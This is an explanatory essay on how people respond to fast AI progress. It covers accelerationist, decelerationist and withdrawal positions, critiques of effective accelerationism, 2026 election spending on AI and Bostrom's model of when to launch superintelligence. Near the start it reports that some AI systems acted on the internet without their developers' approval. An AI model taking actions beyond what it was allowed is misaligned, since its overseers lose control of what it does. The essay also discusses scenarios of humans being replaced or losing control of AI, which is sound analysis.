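# Speeding up, slowing down and withdrawing: three responses to advanced AI

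## Three responses and the questions they answer

Acceleration, deceleration and withdrawal are three responses to the rapid advance of artificial intelligence (AI). Acceleration is the view that AI capabilities should advance at least as fast as they do now, with few restraints. Deceleration is the view that they should advance more slowly than they would if nobody intervened. Withdrawal means that a person or community limits their own use of AI or work on it, whatever the rest of the world does.

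The argument over how fast to develop AI moved to the centre of American politics in September 2026. According to Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, it came to a head after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Both companies had recently disclosed that some of their AI systems had acted on the internet without approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea.

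### Basic terms

A model is a computer program that developers train rather than write by hand. They run it on large amounts of data while an automatic procedure adjusts it until its outputs improve. One of the main ways to make a model more capable is to train it with more computing power, which is why companies are building data centres, large halls of specialised chips. Engineers can also improve the algorithms, which raises capability without extra computing power, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and the companies that build it, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called laboratories.

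Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Some people also require the system's behavior to reflect human values. A system that faithfully helped its user build a weapon would meet the first definition but not this stricter one.

The catastrophe probability, often written P(doom), is the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has long given 10 to 20 per cent, but for AI "going bad", a vaguer event with no date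 attached. These estimates are personal judgements, often about different outcomes.

"Safety" has more than one meaning in this debate. Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, that people in one faction use it to refer to the risk of extinction and people in another to bias and discrimination.

### Speed, means and participation

Most confusion about the three responses comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is how fast AI should advance worldwide. The second is what means anyone may use to change that speed. The third is how far each person will take part.

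Accelerationists and decelerationists disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Deceleration takes several forms. A halt stops the development of more powerful AI indefinitely, and its supporters would lift it only once stated conditions hold. A pause stops development for a limited time. Pacing means continuing development slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It is harder to place because its supporters care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall rate.

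People who agree on how fast AI should advance can still disagree about policy. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, both called for restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington in September. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and to cut China off completely from American AI technology. People who want faster development also differ among themselves. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) belong to a movement that began online in 2022 and treats unrestrained technological growth as a moral good. They share a dislike of regulation with what Texas Public Radio calls the tech right, whose members care more about American dominance over China.

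A person can also think slower progress would be better but oppose every available means of slowing it, perhaps because they believe that no government could enforce the rules or that enforcement would give governments too much power. Such a person is a decelerationist in preference but may always vote with the accelerationists.

Whether to use AI is a separate question from how fast it should be developed. A novelist who refuses to write with AI may want AI for medical research to be developed faster. Another may refuse it and campaign for a halt, and a third may have no opinion about the industry. All three have withdrawn to some degree, but they don't share a view on speed. Plenty of people could also use a chatbot every day and still want its makers to slow down.

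Acceleration and deceleration do not cover every opinion about AI policy either. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, prefers rules for particular uses of AI and does not ask for a slowdown. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. The AI ethics camp is most concerned with harms that already exist, such as biased hiring systems and mass surveillance. Some of its remedies might slow the industry down as a side effect.

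### Exit and voice

The most useful distinction between withdrawal and protest comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. People dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave it, which he called exit, or speak up and try to improve it, which he called voice. For example, a dissatisfied customer can exit by changing brands or use voice by writing to the manager.

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) uses the settlement of America as its prime example of exit. The people who left Europe, and later the people who moved west, were not trying to improve the places they left, and any effect they had on those places was unintended. Withdrawal from AI, in its pure form, is the same kind of exit. A family might keep chatbots out of the house because it prefers to live that way, without trying to influence anyone else.

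Many cases mix exit and voice. Hirschman gave the example of the hippies of the 1960s, who dropped out of ordinary society so conspicuously that he thought them closer to voice than the pioneers had been. His later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), states that the two are not mutually exclusive. A public boycott of an AI company, for instance, uses exit as a form of voice. One rough test is whether the person would carry on if nobody else ever noticed or followed. The family without chatbots would, but most boycotters would no longer see a reason to.

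Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion piece from November 2026, would give a divided result. Its author delights in a small city with two typewriter shops and suggests that people may want a tool that AI cannot reach, in case electricity and the internet fail for long periods. That much is withdrawal, or preparation for it. The author also argues that the public should refuse superintelligence for now and choose technology that serves the public good, which is voice. (The piece includes a question that the author put to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so the withdrawal is far from complete.)

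Hirschman's two warnings about exit also apply to AI. When the people who care most about quality leave an organisation, it loses those who would have used voice most effectively. He also argued that a true exit is possible only from a private good. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription still lives with AI's effects on the labour market and on the security of the software that runs hospitals.

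### Four hard cases

The first case is a laboratory head who asks for a slowdown while training new models, as Amodei has done. In September he called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. By mid-November Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and was about to sell shares to the public, as the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195*. Amodei's stated view on speed makes him a decelerationist of the pacing kind, but he has not withdrawn from anything. Critics call this hypocrisy, as Africanews records in its guide to the debate. They have a point, because a company at the frontier adds to the speed its head complains of. But wanting everyone to slow down does not commit a person to slowing down alone, just as wanting higher taxes does not commit a person to paying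 extra voluntarily. The charge would hold if Anthropic's stopping would by itself slow the others, or if Amodei worked against the common rules he asks for. The definitions show only that his position is coherent, not that he holds it sincerely.

An Amish farmer with no view on AI policy can still withdraw from AI by following the community's decisions about which technologies to accept. Calling the farmer a decelerationist as well would attribute an opinion the farmer has never expressed. A village with no internet connection, however, has not withdrawn from AI, because nobody there has chosen to do without it.

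A researcher who resigns and then campaigns combines two responses. Coxon's resignation was exit and his public accusation was voice. He has withdrawn from work on AI and is also a decelerationist. He later pledged to donate his equity, which cuts another tie to Anthropic. Exit and voice were more closely linked in Hinton's case, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon's case suggests that such people can keep their influence after leaving, at least for a while, contrary to what Hirschman's warning implies. He was a junior researcher and, as Prospect points out, other people had been making his claims for years, yet his resignation set off a national argument. It is much harder to observe how far his absence has weakened the cautious side inside Anthropic.

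The last example is an investor who funds AI companies and owns a remote shelter. The shelter is insurance rather than withdrawal, because it limits the harm the investor might suffer from AI without changing what the investor contributes to it. To withdraw, the investor would first have to sell the shares. The funding does not prove a belief in acceleration either. The investor may think that AI is moving too fast, expect it to move at that speed with or without the money, and prefer to profit. A portfolio is therefore poor evidence of the investor's views on speed, and classifying the investor requires asking about them.

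### Where the words come from

The British theorist Benjamin Noys took the word "accelerationism" from Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light* and popularised it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) as a label for a line of French thinkers he opposed. Two of them, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, had asked in 1972 whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and a group around him at the University of Warwick took up the second option and imagined a capitalism that would end in machines surpassing and eliminating humanity. The founders of e/acc kept the word but gave it a far more cheerful meaning. Violent far-right accelerationism, whose adherents promote racial violence to bring about the collapse of society, is different.

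"Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult from the online circles around e/acc, and it echoes "incel". Few people call themselves decels. "Doomer" is similarly derogatory, though journalists now use it as an ordinary label. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

"Luddite" is the oldest of these insults and the least accurate. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, mainly in the Midlands and the north, and issued threats in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them had worked with machines all their lives. They objected to employers using machines to make shoddy goods, replace trained workers with cheaper untrained ones, and push down wages. Parliament responded in 1812 by making the destruction of stocking frames a capital crime. The Luddites did not withdraw from anything,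 and calling them decelerationists would be a stretch. Their closest counterparts in 2026 are the people Gage calls AI populists, whose question is who has power over the technology.

### The camps in autumn 2026

Texas Public Radio, The New York Times and Africanews each divided the field differently. The main figures are sorted below, roughly, by what they say about speed.

| Position on speed | Who held it | What they asked for |
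|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Sacks, Trump | Light regulation or none, and no slowdown |
| Slower, by pacing | Amodei, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Musk; with more reserve, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | A slower pace for the industry, with oversight |
| Slower, by a pause or ban | Sanders | A pause until rules exist, and no superintelligence |
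| No slowdown, but some rules | Pichai, Senator John Thune | Guardrails for particular uses or the riskiest models |
| Speed is not the main issue | The AI ethics camp, Narayanan and Kapoor, AI populists | Varied: remedies for present harms, or limits on corporate power |

Several of these people are hard to classify. The New York Times listed Altman among those who had shifted, since he had favoured regulation in 2023, softened his position by 2025 and then agreed with Amodei. Africanews placed his company, OpenAI, in the cautious middle but described it as still accelerating. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. Neither outlet had a category for people who withdraw, which is unsurprising because both were surveying what people want from governments and companies.

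Leading the Future, which accelerationists fund, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered in November's midterms, according to the post-election edition of *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, or 44 of 45 by the Center for AI Safety's later count. Neither result clearly shows what voters think about the speed of AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of AI money is hard to separate from the wider swing, and campaigns against data centres have dealt mostly with electricity bills, noise and the local environment.

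Huang resigned from Nvidia in November and returned less than two weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board reinstated him unanimously and said input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. The fast camp therefore kept its most prominent industrialist. OpenAI, which advocates pacing, released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in the same month. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, it also published figures on how its models' basic training had improved over time and proposed that the industry use such figures to measure its pace.

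## Effective accelerationism and the case for free markets in AI

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) draws on two arguments, and a person can accept either without the other. The first, from physics, is that intelligence has a natural tendency to grow. The second, from economics, is that technology makes people better off and that free markets guide it better than governments do.

### The argument from physics

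The movement's best-known founder writes as Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he recalls meeting another founder, Bayeslord, in Twitter's audio chatrooms. They bonded over mocking AI safety advocates and effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI.

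Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The text is a list of loose points, but the core of it can be put in five steps:

1. Matter tends towards arrangements that capture more usable energy and dissipate it, which means turning it into forms, such as waste heat, that can do little or no further work.
2. Living things are such arrangements. So are intelligence and markets, which find new sources of energy and put them to use.
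3. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence and larger civilisations.
4. People should help to bring about what the universe favours.
5. So they should speed up AI and let markets direct it.

Step 1 overstates a real result. Jezos and Bayeslord rely on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which builds on a theorem about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. In simplified form, the theorem is

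P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that a process releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a process releases heat equal to 10 kT, it is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than the same process is to run backwards. This is why ash and smoke do not turn back into logs. But the equation compares a process with its own reversal. It does not compare one possible future with another. England extended the mathematics to different outcomes, and there the energy a system absorbs and dissipates is only one factor among several. Another is how easily the system can reach each outcome. A log in a dry shed would release plenty of heat if it burned, yet it can lie there for decades because nothing sets it alight. No general law makes the most dissipative future the most probable one.

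Step 2 is true of living things, which do consume usable energy, but so do many things that nobody wants more of. A wildfire dissipates the energy stored in a forest much faster than the animals living there would, and a nuclear war would dissipate a great deal within hours. Even if matter did tend towards dissipation, that would not lead specifically to intelligence, let alone to a civilisation worth living in.

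Jezos and Bayeslord also draw on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness to the genetic variation in fitness within it. They infer that a society needs variety and competition to keep adapting, and that regulation suppresses both. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, which can be harmful to others, as with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The nearest equivalent for a company is survival and growth, and the theorem does not distinguish between growth from serving customers well and growth from pushing costs onto other people.

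Step 4 infers what people ought to do from what is the case, though David Hume pointed out the gap between the two in the eighteenth century. A reader's comment beneath the *Notes* gives the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. He tells her it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. His account of the nitrogen cycle may be accurate, but it gives her no reason to go without treatment.

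It is also puzzling that an inevitable process would need a movement to promote it. Jezos and bayeslord expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored", but if nature guarantees this result, regulators cannot prevent it and nobody needs to campaign against them. (Regulators are also products of evolution, so it is unclear why markets should express the will of the universe and parliaments should not.) A defender can fairly answer that a trend may be certain in the long run while its timing stays open, and that campaigners are part of how it happens. But this does not explain why sooner would be better than later, a question that cannot be answered with physics.

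### Restating the argument as a claim about value

The best defence of effective accelerationism starts from the value judgement that conscious, intelligent life is good and more of it is better, rather than trying to derive what people should do from nature. It holds that such life cannot last or spread without energy and better technology, and that a civilisation that stands still will eventually meet a disaster it cannot handle. It uses physics only to describe what growth requires. This avoids Hume's objection, and many people who have never heard of e/acc would agree with some of it.

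However, it is a weak argument for speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future, while an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean a loss a hundred times as large on average. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore accept long delays for tiny gains in safety, unless delay adds to the danger. An accelerationist would have to show that delay does add to the danger, or that haste adds practically no risk.

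The restated argument also depends on AI being conscious. Jezos and Bayeslord suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They tell readers not to worry about highly intelligent "zombies", meaning systems with no inner experience, because such systems would lose out to conscious ones. They cite no experiment for either claim. If they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could fill the universe with machines that have no value by Jezos and Bayeslord's own standard.

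People who hold a person-affecting view would reject the argument at an earlier step. They count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so they think the absence of a vast future population wrongs nobody. To persuade them, an accelerationist has to point to benefits for people alive now, such as getting medical treatments sooner.

### The argument from markets

The investor Marc Andreessen made the economic case in two essays of 2023, "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. His ties to e/acc were open: 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* points out that he put the acronym in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's leaders. The argument runs roughly as follows:

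1. Technology is the main source of improvements in human welfare.
2. Markets find good uses for technology better than planners do.
3. Safety rules mostly end up protecting established companies from competition.
4. So governments should let companies develop AI as fast as they can, with few rules.

Andreessen opens the manifesto with a list of what he calls lies that people are told about technology, including that it takes jobs, increases inequality and ruins the environment. Premise 1 has a good deal of historical support over the long run, since sanitation, vaccines, fertiliser and electricity made most people's lives longer and easier. But the premise is about technology as a whole, and it does not imply that each technology helps or that faster is always better. Lead in petrol damaged children's brains for decades until governments banned it, and aviation became very safe under strict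 regulation.

According to Fortune (2023), the manifesto supports premise 2 by arguing that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems do not look after individuals because they do not have to. Andreessen describes markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upwards without end, though Fortune notes that he passes over several centuries of market crashes. Jezos and Bayeslord make a fuller case against planners. They argue that officials see only part of what is happening, that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt or mistaken person at the top can spoil the whole system. They add that even officials with perfect information would have to rely on models simple enough for people to understand, which would fail to predict something as complicated as an economy.

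This argument is persuasive about finding uses for AI, since no ministry could have listed in advance everything that people now do with chatbots. It is much less persuasive about harm to outsiders, because a price reflects a product's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but not its effects on anyone else, which economists call externalities. A company might expect to earn $1 billion from releasing a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release makes the world worse off in expectation. But if the company owns $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it will go ahead. Courts could not correct this by awarding larger damages, because the company could not pay them, and nobody could sue if the model caused human extinction.

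O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and compare it to managing twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They argue that competition, profit and speed push developers away from safety and sustainability. Their paper argues for an economy that no longer aims at growth, a starting point few accelerationists would accept. But an economist who wants as much growth as possible has the same reason to worry about unpriced harm to outsiders.

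Accelerationists have two good replies. The first is that markets can leave benefits unpriced too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created, which suggests that markets produce too little innovation. The second is that a market failure does not prove a government would do better, since officials can misjudge risks or favour their friends. Both replies work well for ordinary products, but neither gives a company a reason to avoid what worries decelerationists, a small chance of a disaster far larger than the company's own assets.

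### The claim that safety rules protect incumbents

Andreessen describes the politics of regulation as "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase that the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from the bans because they sold alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, Andreessen casts people who sincerely worry about AI as the Baptists and companies that would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes, he argued that the bootleggers usually win, gaining insulation from competition and forming a cartel.

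Regulation can favour large companies over small ones. If obeying a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 50 per cent. Large companies can also afford lobbyists who help write the rules. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and a rule that applies only to the largest companies burdens incumbents most.

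Political spending is a partial test of the claim that safety rules mainly protect leading companies. If the claim were true, those companies should want the rules. Anthropic funds a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards, which fits the claim, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman has paid to fight such rules. A company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule is good. Seat belt manufacturers profit from laws that require seat belts, and seat belts still save lives. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups and benefits from light regulation.

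Andreessen thought the big AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can" but never form a government-protected cartel, according to *Why AI will save the world*, a reader's highlights from his essay on buchman.co.il. Competition with China was another of his reasons for speed.

### Land, the left and the replacement of humans

Nick Land had treated capitalism as a kind of intelligence long before e/acc did, as Jezos and Bayeslord acknowledge. For Land, capitalism and technology form a process that runs itself and humans do not control. He welcomed where he thought it was going, writing in his 1990s essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He did not promise that people would be healthier or richer, so evidence that AI harms people would not count against his view.

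In a 2013 manifesto and the book *Inventing the Future* (2015), the left accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that capitalism holds technology back and directs it to trivial ends. They called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone and a culture that attached less importance to work. They share Andreessen's view that technology can free people from hardship, but want collective control instead of the market. The objection about planners' limited knowledge applies fully to their proposal. They were also writing about the automation of jobs, before today's AI systems existed. Public ownership could spread the profits of an advanced system more fairly, but it would not make the system do what its owners intend.

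It is less clear whether e/acc shares Land's acceptance of human replacement, because its founders have said things on both sides. Jezos and bayeslord write that "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They describe some in the movement, including Jezos, as post-humanists, and they think consciousness will have to move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars. They add that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species had feared the new species that branched off from it.

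Effective accelerationists, however, say they want "to maintain the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence". According to a contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Jezos has also denied that AI will kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a reason to think the outcome would be bad, but it doesn't explain why it won't happen. The contributor suggests that the real disagreement is over whether markets will keep AI aligned by themselves.

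None of these statements calls for anyone's death, but together they amount to accepting that conscious machines may succeed humanity. A future without humans could still preserve "life and intelligence". Many supporters don't go that far. According to *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, most simply like new technology, expect it to improve people's lives, and see a ban on AI as similar to a ban on penicillin.

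### From online movement to election spending

When accelerationists entered electoral politics, they mostly dropped the arguments from physics. They worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network is not an e/acc organisation, and it has the conventional aims of light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the network followed the plan of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in 2024, which was to raise a huge sum, punish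 candidates who favoured unwelcome rules and reward allies in both parties.

A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to campaign for stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic instead gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money went to elections. The figures below for spending and winners come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

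| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

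These totals add up to about $117 million. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted $79 million, but it covered only House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the gap.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an ally. The fight also weakened the network's support within the industry. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he would not give again.

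Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. When Sledge analysed the spending in late October, only 5 per cent had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee made one large late outlay, spending $4.8 million in South Carolina to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. (NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million.) Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm also backed losing House candidates in Montana and North Carolina.

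The pro-regulation side also had mixed results. Public First helped Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, win House seats, but several Republicans it supported lost. A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, and both lost.

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it spent heavily on safe seats, which its candidates would probably have won anyway. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anger about data centres, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. But there was a wider swing to the Democrats, so the results are better evidence that accelerationist money could not buy competitive seats than that voters chose a slower pace for AI.

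The money also didn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Yet the network may not need many loyal allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a minority can block a bill much more easily than a majority can pass one. But without a new federal law, states can keep writing their own, which is what the network's funders most wanted to prevent.

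### No condition for stopping

E/acc's typical failure is that its advocates don't say what evidence would justify stopping. They can blame disappointing benefits on regulation and answer an attack by AI systems with a call for better AI defences. Either response might be right in a given case, but if advocates treat every bad result as a reason to go faster, they cannot learn from experience that the policy is wrong. It is fair to call this faith, as Jezos and Bayeslord do when they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

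In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen made the same complaint about people who fear AI, asking what their testable hypothesis was, what would prove it false and how anyone would know that danger was near. Those are good questions, and he should answer them about his own position too.

An accelerationist could reply that markets already stop bad products, because customers abandon them, investors lose money and competitors offer something better. This works when people survive the mistake and can tell who made it. But it would not work for an irreversible loss of control over AI, because the correction would come too late.

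Accelerationists could repair their doctrine by setting limits based on their own reasons for valuing AI, and they would still be accelerationists. Someone who values AI because it will spread consciousness could agree to stop if there were good evidence that the systems replacing people were not conscious. Someone who values AI because it improves human welfare could name a level of deaths or lost income that would change their mind.

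## The cost of delay in human lives

People who favour speed often point out that delay can lead to deaths too. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, it might have saved many of the people who die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk would be worth accepting for that benefit. The project was surprising because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject.

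Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to a risky operation for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes the person-affecting view throughout, counting only what happens to people alive now.

### Launching now or never

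Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

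(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 is the yearly risk of death before the launch, m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent.

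The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years, and it stays high even if the medical benefits are doubtful. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of extending life at all, life expectancy after success would average 176 years, and launching would still raise life expectancy at any catastrophe probability below 77 per cent. The size of the possible extension matters more. If superintelligence could add only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

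### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but people would die during the wait. Take a one-year delay when the catastrophe probability is 20 per cent. Launching now gives an expected 0.8 × 1400 = 1,120 years. With a yearly death risk of 1/40, someone who waits gets about one more year of ordinary life and has a 39/40 chance of surviving until the launch. If the delay lowers the catastrophe probability to y, waiting is better when

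1 + (39/40) × (1 − y) × 1400 > 1120

so y has to be about 18 per cent or less. A delay that lowered the risk only to 19 per cent would cost more years of life than it saved. If the risk were 1 per cent to begin with, a year's delay would not pay even if it removed the danger completely.

Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. At 10 per cent a year, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. The best time to launch is then

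t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the catastrophe probability today and r is the continuous rate of safety progress (about 0.105 for 10 per cent a year). If t comes out negative, it is best to launch at once. Roughly, the formula means that it is worth waiting as long as another year of safety work would lower the catastrophe probability by more than the chance of dying in that year and so missing a successful launch.

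Bostrom then makes three changes to the model. He applies a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year of life counts about 3 per cent less than the one before. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. He also lets extra years matter less to someone who already has many, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. In the table below, each of the last three columns adds one of these changes to the column before it.

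| Risk today | Yearly safety progress | Best delay, counting life-years only | With discounting | And a better life | And diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
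| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 10% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon finished, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. The last row is close to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt because they regard catastrophe as almost certain. Even in that row, the best delay is less than 20 years if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

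Launching at the best time can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, as the last column shows, and launching then still has a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Discounting greatly changes the results. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. This makes a successful launch worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, and lowers the go/no-go threshold from 97 to 44 per cent. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for it.

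The model also overstates the loss of life from short delays, because it gives everyone a 1/40 (2.5 per cent) chance of dying each year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the one-year delay in the example would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 to 19.5 per cent, and the eight-month delay in the table would grow to roughly ten years. At that level of risk, it would still be best to launch at once if safety work progressed by only 1 per cent a year.

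### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom doubts that safety work would progress steadily. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it in their research. He therefore expects a "safety windfall" soon after AGI becomes available. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, and later work reduces it much less.

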